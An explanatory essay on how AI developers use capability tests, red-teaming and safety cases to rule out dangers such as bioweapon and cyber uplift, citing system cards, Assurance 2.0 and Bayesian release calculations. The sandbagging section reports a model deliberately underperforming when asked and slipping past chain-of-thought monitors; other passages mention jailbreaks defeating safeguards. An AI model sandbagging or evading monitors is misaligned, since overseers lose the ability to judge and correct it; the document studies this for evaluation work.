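Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had cleared. The company could no longer confidently rule out that the new model could help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

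The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One of the controls limits how quickly data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes it harder to copy the weights unnoticed because the file is so large. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

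In 2025, OpenAI similarly treated one of its GPT-5 models as High in biology and chemistry. Its Preparedness Framework uses that rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. According to text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition and called its approach precautionary.

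The precaution still applied a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level and four for the Critical level, which covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The table gives the best reported scores, with refusals counted as correct in the High tests.

| Level | What the model had to do | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | troubleshoot virology experiments | 63.1% | 31% |
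| High | correct errors in published lab protocols | 45.4% | 54% |
| High | answer questions about tacit lab knowledge | 90.0% | 80% |
| High | correct errors in unpublished lab protocols | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Critical | predict how well altered viral shells package DNA | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Critical | predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Critical | predict which coronaviruses can enter which cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
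| Critical | predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones. OpenAI treated it as High and ruled out Critical. If each High test measured a strictly necessary ability, Astra's low score on published protocols would have been enough to rule out High. OpenAI weighed the four results together, so it used them as predictors.

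The results also show how uneven a model's abilities can be. Astra did better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, both in its score and relative to the experts who set the thresholds, even though the unpublished protocols rely on hands-on knowledge that is not available online.

The argument for ruling out Critical is closer to the ideal proxy. Predicting the effects of mutations in a well-studied human protein is more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI believes a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set three of them.

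### What it took to confirm a danger

Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed danger. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

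On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The perfect score did not confirm the danger, because the model might have remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

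Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system on test machines. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. The most direct evidence came from letting Astra do something very close to the dangerous task. Testers can do this in a sandbox for software, but not for a pandemic virus.

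By then, OpenAI could no longer use the kind of proxy in Goemans and colleagues' template to rule out a danger in its strongest models. It had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

### Which dangers tests still rule out

OpenAI's flagship models moved up a level in two of the company's three risk categories within five months. The ratings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the GPT-6 card and a passage from the GPT-6.2 card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

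| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | High | High | below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI still rates GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical in biology and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that either model should be rated Critical in biology but is not confident, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

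The nonprofit SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, including those of a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. SecureBio's most consequential finding was that, with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Once tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the safety argument depends on safeguards like these.

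Anthropic restricts what the public can do with its models in biology and cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in both fields. Such restrictions make sense whether tests confirmed a danger or only failed to rule it out, so a reader can't infer from them which happened.

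Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now tracks intermediate capability levels that trigger an assessment and proportionate protections before a model reaches a critical level. According to ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cyber ability without reaching the critical level.

### When evaluators do not bring out the full ability

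A test can wrongly clear a model if evaluators did not get the best performance out of it. Bringing out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work in many steps, or further training on examples of the task.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. A test for attacks by a disgruntled office worker needs less than a test for attacks by a government. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the set-up until it causes no more avoidable failures and further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government may have private data on software flaws that would let it improve the model more than any evaluator could. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to allow for such improvements.

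On the biology tests, Astra's viral packaging score would have to rise by only 14% to reach the threshold, while its coronavirus score would have to rise by 67%. OpenAI describes all its test scores as a lower bound on what the model might do with better prompts, further training or more time.

Refusals can hide ability too. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, a raw score of 63.3%, which is below the 80% threshold. Counting its 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct raises the score to 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out, as SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction puts the score above the threshold. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

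### When the model underperforms on purpose

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive evaluators by sandbagging. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can now do this, although the researchers had to ask it to.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, so an evaluator who set the danger threshold at 75%, for example, would have cleared it. A monitor then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of sandbagging. Astra did not hide what it was doing when told only that someone was monitoring its reasoning. When told to evade detection, it got past the monitor on more than 89% of the questions it had deliberately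 failed. The monitor caught Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly every time.

Catching a tenth of the sandbagged answers might still be enough to expose the model. A drop of 15.9 percentage points means about 64 more wrong answers. If the monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But a monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers would also flag about eight answers from a model that was doing its best. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

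OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in its products. This layer caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, and 2.1% of the sandbagging on the software test when Astra was trying to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute found two changes that could make it easier for Astra to evade monitors. Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

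Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems hard enough to require written reasoning while it worked on a programming task. A monitor that saw everything the model wrote and did always noticed the secret work. A plan that takes a lot of reasoning may therefore still be visible, but deliberately giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes very little reasoning.

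Goemans and colleagues propose further training as a check that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. Evaluators train the model on examples of successful performance and test it again. If its score jumps, it may have been hiding an ability. If it doesn't, the evaluators have some evidence that the low score was genuine. But this test can also miss a hidden ability, because the examples might be poorly suited to the model or the training might not carry over to new tasks.

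### Is precaution worth its cost?

Treating a model as dangerous after an inconclusive test has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It warned users that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 filters might sometimes affect harmless requests.

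Restricting models because they pass these tests becomes harder to justify as models improve. If nearly every new model passes, the tests no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. For this reason, OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three High biology tests that Astra passed. A developer that relied on such tests would restrict nearly every model, which could leave defenders without help while attackers turned to less restricted models.

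Developers who favour precaution can reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad, so even a small probability of danger can justify protection. A developer can lift protections later, but it can't recall stolen weights. Anthropic also said that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

The weighting is open to dispute, especially in cybersecurity, where blocking a defender can also cause harm. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting less. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at extended help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend that access to more defenders.

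How long the burden lasts depends on whether a better test exists. For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI needed 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer. In biology, it still described the High rating as precautionary more than a year after GPT-5. It says further studies of whether models help people with real laboratory work could change this rating, but Goemans and colleagues describe such studies as expensive and methodologically difficult.

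## How should a safety case use one-sided test evidence?

Safety case writers should state, for each test, which verdict is conclusive and under what assumptions. They should also decide, before running the test, what action will follow the other verdict. Otherwise readers may mistake an inconclusive result for proof, and the developer can choose how to interpret a result after seeing it.

### Where a test result enters the argument

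*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is data, such as a test record. Arguments are inferences from evidence to claims, or from narrow claims to broader ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these.

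Suppose the maker of the boiler alarm claims that it protects the staff of a particular boiler room. The maker can divide this claim into three: the device sounds the alarm at every reading above 100, the sensor reads the temperature correctly, and the staff can hear the alarm. A passed test suite supports only the claim about the device, and only if the device has no memory. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing such side-claims into the safety case so that reviewers can see where to look for doubts.

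A safety case covers only its stated setting. If the maker installs the same alarm next to louder machinery, the test record is still valid, but the claim that staff can hear the alarm needs new evidence.

The table shows what a case should state for four kinds of test evidence.

| Evidence | Conclusive verdict | Assumptions | What the other verdict should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive suite | A pass proves the requirement. | The reference model is right. The system is in the fault domain, is deterministic and resets fully. | Check the traces for a forbidden output. If there is none, repair the system and rerun the suite, amend the model or run a complete suite. |
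| Certificate for a neural network | "Certified" proves the property for the inputs covered. | The certifier's mathematics and code are correct, and the developer deploys the same network. | Compute tighter bounds, search for a counterexample or treat the input as uncertified. |
| Red-team campaign | A confirmed harmful output proves that the system can produce it. | The judge was right and the test tools worked. For a violation, the requirement must forbid even one such output. | Report the null result with the effort spent and the success rate on a positive control, then weigh it. |
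| Rule-out test of a capability | A low score rules the danger out. | The danger requires the tested ability, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. | Apply the safeguards for a dangerous model, or run a test closer to the real task. |

After a conclusive pass, any remaining doubt concerns the assumptions. Suppose a controller passes an exhaustive suite, and the tester is 95% sure that the controller has no more states than the suite allows for. If the other assumptions are certain, the tester can be at least 95% sure that it meets the requirement. Running the suite again would not raise that figure, but analysing the source code might.

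### Contradicting a claim or weakening its support

Barrett and colleagues assess confidence with a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step follows logically and the evidence is strong enough for the claims it supports. The developer then searches for defeaters and tries to refute them, or changes the system or the argument to deal with them. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the risk they pose is acceptable.

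Assessors judge how much a piece of evidence contributes by comparing the probability of the claim before and after seeing it. If they were already 94% sure that a model was harmless and a test makes them 95% sure, the test has added little, even though their final confidence is high.

Defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, can apply to different parts of the case. Suppose a developer claims that an office agent never sends confidential files to outsiders, and the supporting evidence is that a red team tried to make it do so and failed.

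| Finding | Kind of defeater | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm that the agent sent out a confidential file. | rebutting: evidence that the claim is false | false |
| The judge program turns out to miss a quarter of all leaks. | undermining: a doubt about the evidence | unsupported |
| The red team wrote only in English, but customers use many languages. | undercutting: a doubt about the inference | unsupported |

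In Assurance 2.0, assessors mark a claim as false if an exact defeater, which asserts the opposite of the claim, holds up. They mark it as unsupported if an exploratory defeater, which only raises a doubt, holds up. The claim and every broader claim that depends on it also remain unsupported while the doubt is unsettled.

An inconclusive test verdict neither supports a claim nor shows that it is false. A verdict is inconclusive if, for example, a controller fails an exhaustive suite without giving a forbidden output, or a model scores above the threshold on a rule-out test.

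A safety case's main claim may still be true when a claim supporting it is false. If testers get past a chatbot's content filter, they disprove the claim that nobody can. The product may still cause no serious harm, but the developer needs another argument to show that, perhaps one based on account bans.

### Adding up the doubts

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several subclaims. The product method multiplies the probabilities that each subclaim is true, assuming they are independent. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method adds the probabilities that each subclaim is false.

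Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small piece of an argument based on Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument had seven parts, including side-claims. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each part under either method. If the developer were only 95% sure of each part, confidence in the conclusion would be 70% under the product method and 65% under the sum of doubts.

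A full safety case has many more parts, so its calculated confidence could be much lower. Each uncertain assumption that writers spell out also lowers the result, so thorough writers get lower figures. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using the figures to compare arguments, and they put little weight on the absolute values. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

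*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, the number of known defeaters that the developer has resolved. A reader can't infer from a score of nine out of ten how likely the claim is to be true, and the unresolved defeater may be the most serious one. *Assurance 2.0* links confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

### A release decision in numbers

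Littlewood and Wright note in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that assessors often informally combine tests, experience with similar systems and expert judgement. For a single claim, likelihood ratios make each step of the combination visible.

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to release an office agent and counts a model as unsafe if it leaks confidential files more often than a stated limit. Because this limit allows rare leaks, one confirmed leak does not prove that the model is unsafe.

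Before testing, reviewers think there is a 20% probability that the agent is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. They have also run one red-team campaign on each of 100 models known to be unsafe (the positive controls) and each of 100 models known to be acceptable.

| Result of a campaign | Unsafe models | Acceptable models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no reported leak | 10 | 90 | 1/9 |
| a leak that reviewers confirm | 70 | 2 | 35 |
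| a leak that reviewers still dispute | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

The first campaign against the new agent finds nothing, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36. In the second, the agent sends out a file marked confidential, but reviewers disagree about whether its contents were secret. This disputed leak raises the odds to 1 to 14, a probability of 6.5%.

The developer considers releasing an unsafe agent 50 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, so Kaur's rule requires the odds that the agent is unsafe to be no higher than 1 to 50 at release. If a needless delay counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss is about 3.2 units from releasing the agent now and about 0.9 from waiting. The developer therefore runs a third campaign, which finds nothing. The odds fall to 1 to 130, and the developer releases the agent.

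The decision depended heavily on how the reviewers classified the disputed leak. If they had dismissed it and recorded a null result, the odds after two campaigns would have been 1 to 324, and the developer would have released the agent without a third campaign. If they had confirmed it, the odds would have been almost even.

The decision also depends on the starting odds. Reviewers who started with even odds would end at 1 to 32 after the same three campaigns and would keep waiting. The case should state its starting odds and how much worse one wrong decision would be than the other, so that readers can repeat the calculation with their own values.

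### When campaigns share blind spots

The calculation assumes that each campaign has an independent chance of catching an unsafe model. Suppose instead that 8 of the 100 unsafe control models have a flaw that no team knows how to look for, so they pass campaigns as often as acceptable models do. The counts in the table can stay the same, but most of the unsafe models that pass a first campaign would have the hidden flaw. An unsafe model that has passed once would pass a second campaign 66% of the time, compared with 10% if the campaigns were independent.

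| Results so far | Odds if campaigns are independent | Odds with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| one null result | 1 to 36 | 1 to 36 |
| and a disputed leak | 1 to 14 | 1 to 25 |
| and a second null result | 1 to 130 | 1 to 48 |
| and many more null results | close to zero | close to 1 to 50 |

With the blind spot, the third campaign no longer justifies release. The odds that the model is unsafe fall towards 1 to 50 with further null results but never reach it. That limit is the starting odds multiplied by 8%, the share of unsafe models that no team can recognise.

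The developer needs a different kind of evidence. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E<sub>2</sub>, adds to the first, E<sub>1</sub>, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>) / P(C | E<sub>1</sub>) = P(E<sub>2</sub> | C, E<sub>1</sub>) / P(E<sub>2</sub> | E<sub>1</sub>)

A second piece of evidence helps most if it is likely when the claim is true but unlikely when the claim is false, even given the first piece. A null result from a team that can inspect the model's internal activity may therefore add more than another null result from a team that reuses the earlier prompts.

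The experts who estimate probabilities can also share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with 50 instances of one language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 roles between them. On 100 forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than human forecasters. When the researchers ran it ten times on eight defeaters, its estimates for each had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. They present this consistency as an advantage, but instances of one model may agree because they make the same mistake.

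### Repair and retest

If a developer changes a model after a failure, earlier passes apply only to the previous version. A network with new weights needs a new certificate. After repairing a controller, the developer has to rerun the whole exhaustive suite, because the proof combines the outputs of all the tests on one implementation.

The developer can reuse the exhaustive suite because the theorem covers every system in the fault domain, even one whose programmers have seen the tests. But red-team prompts become weaker evidence once a developer has trained the model on them.

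Stopping at the first clean run also biases the result. A model with a harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. If the developer keeps drawing new sets of 299 until one produces no harm, the unchanged model has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. Readers can correct for this only if the safety case reports every run.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how long a retest should be, after discussing the problem with people assessing a nuclear reactor's protection software. Each time the reactor needed to be shut down safely counted as a "demand" on the software, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. If all failure probabilities are considered equally likely before testing, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the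 software meets this target.

One proposal was to repair any fault and then repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. They calculated the total number of demands needed, including those before the failures, for two kinds of target.

| Failures so far | To be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | To have an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
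|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete another 5,635 failure-free demands to meet the failure-rate target. If it comes on demand 4,602, the retest needs only 2,033, fewer than the original test. A target for getting through the next 1,000 demands without failure would require 5,079 instead of 2,033, and under that target a retest is always longer than the test before it. Littlewood and Wright prefer this kind of target for safety-critical systems because users want to know whether the system will get through its next period of use.

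For software that runs continuously, this kind of target leads to a simple formula. After j failures in t hours of testing, the probability of another t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure is

(t / (t + t<sub>0</sub>))<sup>j + 1</sup>

If a test produces no failures, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance that the system will run for another period as long as the test without failing. One failure during the test lowers that chance to 25%.

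These rules are cautious in giving no credit for the repair, but they also assume that the repair doesn't make the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make it. This is a serious concern for language models, since further training to block one attack can change the answers to unrelated prompts. A cautious developer could therefore discard the old clean results but still count the old failure. The failure-rate target would then require 6,634 new demands, the same number as after a failure on the first demand.

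The test inputs must also be representative of real use. The reactor's owner could generate representative demands with a simulator, but red teams deliberately choose prompts that might cause a failure.

### Published safety cases

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses red-team results to estimate how much effort an attack would take. The hypothetical developer in the paper already knows that, without safeguards, an AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer argues that safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

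A paid red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after a given amount of time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds this time to the results.

An "uplift model" then converts the effort into risk. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time and how much damage a success would cause. Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards needs 20 days and 200 answers for a 10% chance of success. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days for the same chance, and many novices will give up before then. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if the assistant did not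 exist.

One published equation appears to contain a mistake. It calculates the risk without any AI assistant using the success rates of novices who have an assistant without safeguards. Taken literally, this would make the safeguarded assistant appear to reduce the risk of an attack. The calculation should instead use novices' success rates without AI.

The red team keeps searching after release, including on black markets where attackers might buy jailbreaks. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example values, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk then took three months to reach the threshold. A one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

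The developer patches known jailbreaks more often during the evaluation than after release, so the evaluation could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues answer that, according to experts, a novice would gain nothing extra from having more than three requests answered a day.

They also assume, for two reasons, that the model behaves in the evaluation as it would after release. The first is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could evade a monitor when asked to has weakened this reason. The second reason, which the finding doesn't affect, is that a model is unlikely to have goals of its own that would lead it to help novices cause this kind of harm.

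Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their uplift model is simple and its inputs are highly uncertain. Cautious estimates can help, but if they are too cautious, developers will face repeated false alarms.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, shows why a safety case for one model may not hold for another. In 33,924 games, three AI agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target, and a rule determined which agent was eliminated if they fell short. Eliminating the agent with the most resources was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, whose groups lost 9% of their members on average, and the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups lost 58%. Chen therefore proposes approving rules only for a stated setting and group of models, with continued monitoring.

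Kaur proposes a reporting form that would let readers check the red-team evidence in a safety case. It includes the number of independent trials, the success rate on a positive control and the starting odds. If a harm may be too rare to test for, the developer says so on the form and names the other evidence it relies on.

### The problem of confirmation bias

Developers who write safety cases for their own systems want to show that they are safe. Barrett and colleagues warn that this makes developers prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a developer might test for a dangerous ability with tasks unlikely to bring it out. In the office-agent example, bias could lead reviewers to dismiss the disputed leak, which would be enough to get the agent released.

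Barrett and colleagues reply that the developer's team should make the strongest argument for safety, and that the developer should appoint challengers from inside and outside the company to look for flaws in it. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and defence largely correct each other. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a similar practice in Assurance 2.0, where reviewers develop counterclaims and whole counter-cases.

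Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

The comparison with a trial has limits, because a developer usually controls what its challengers can see and makes the final decision itself. Committing to rules in advance can help, and Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision criteria before release decisions. The office agent's reviewers would then have to agree on how to treat a disputed leak before they knew the release depended on it.

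### What governments ask for

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to providing several elements of a safety case. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, they must explain in a report why they consider the risks acceptable and what safety margins they have allowed. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, in effect listing possible defeaters in advance. The code also calls for evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, with some exceptions.

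The United States has asked for less detail. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

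According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

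The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also don't specify what evidence the auditors should examine, so an auditor could confirm that a company runs red-team tests without judging whether the null results support its safety claims.
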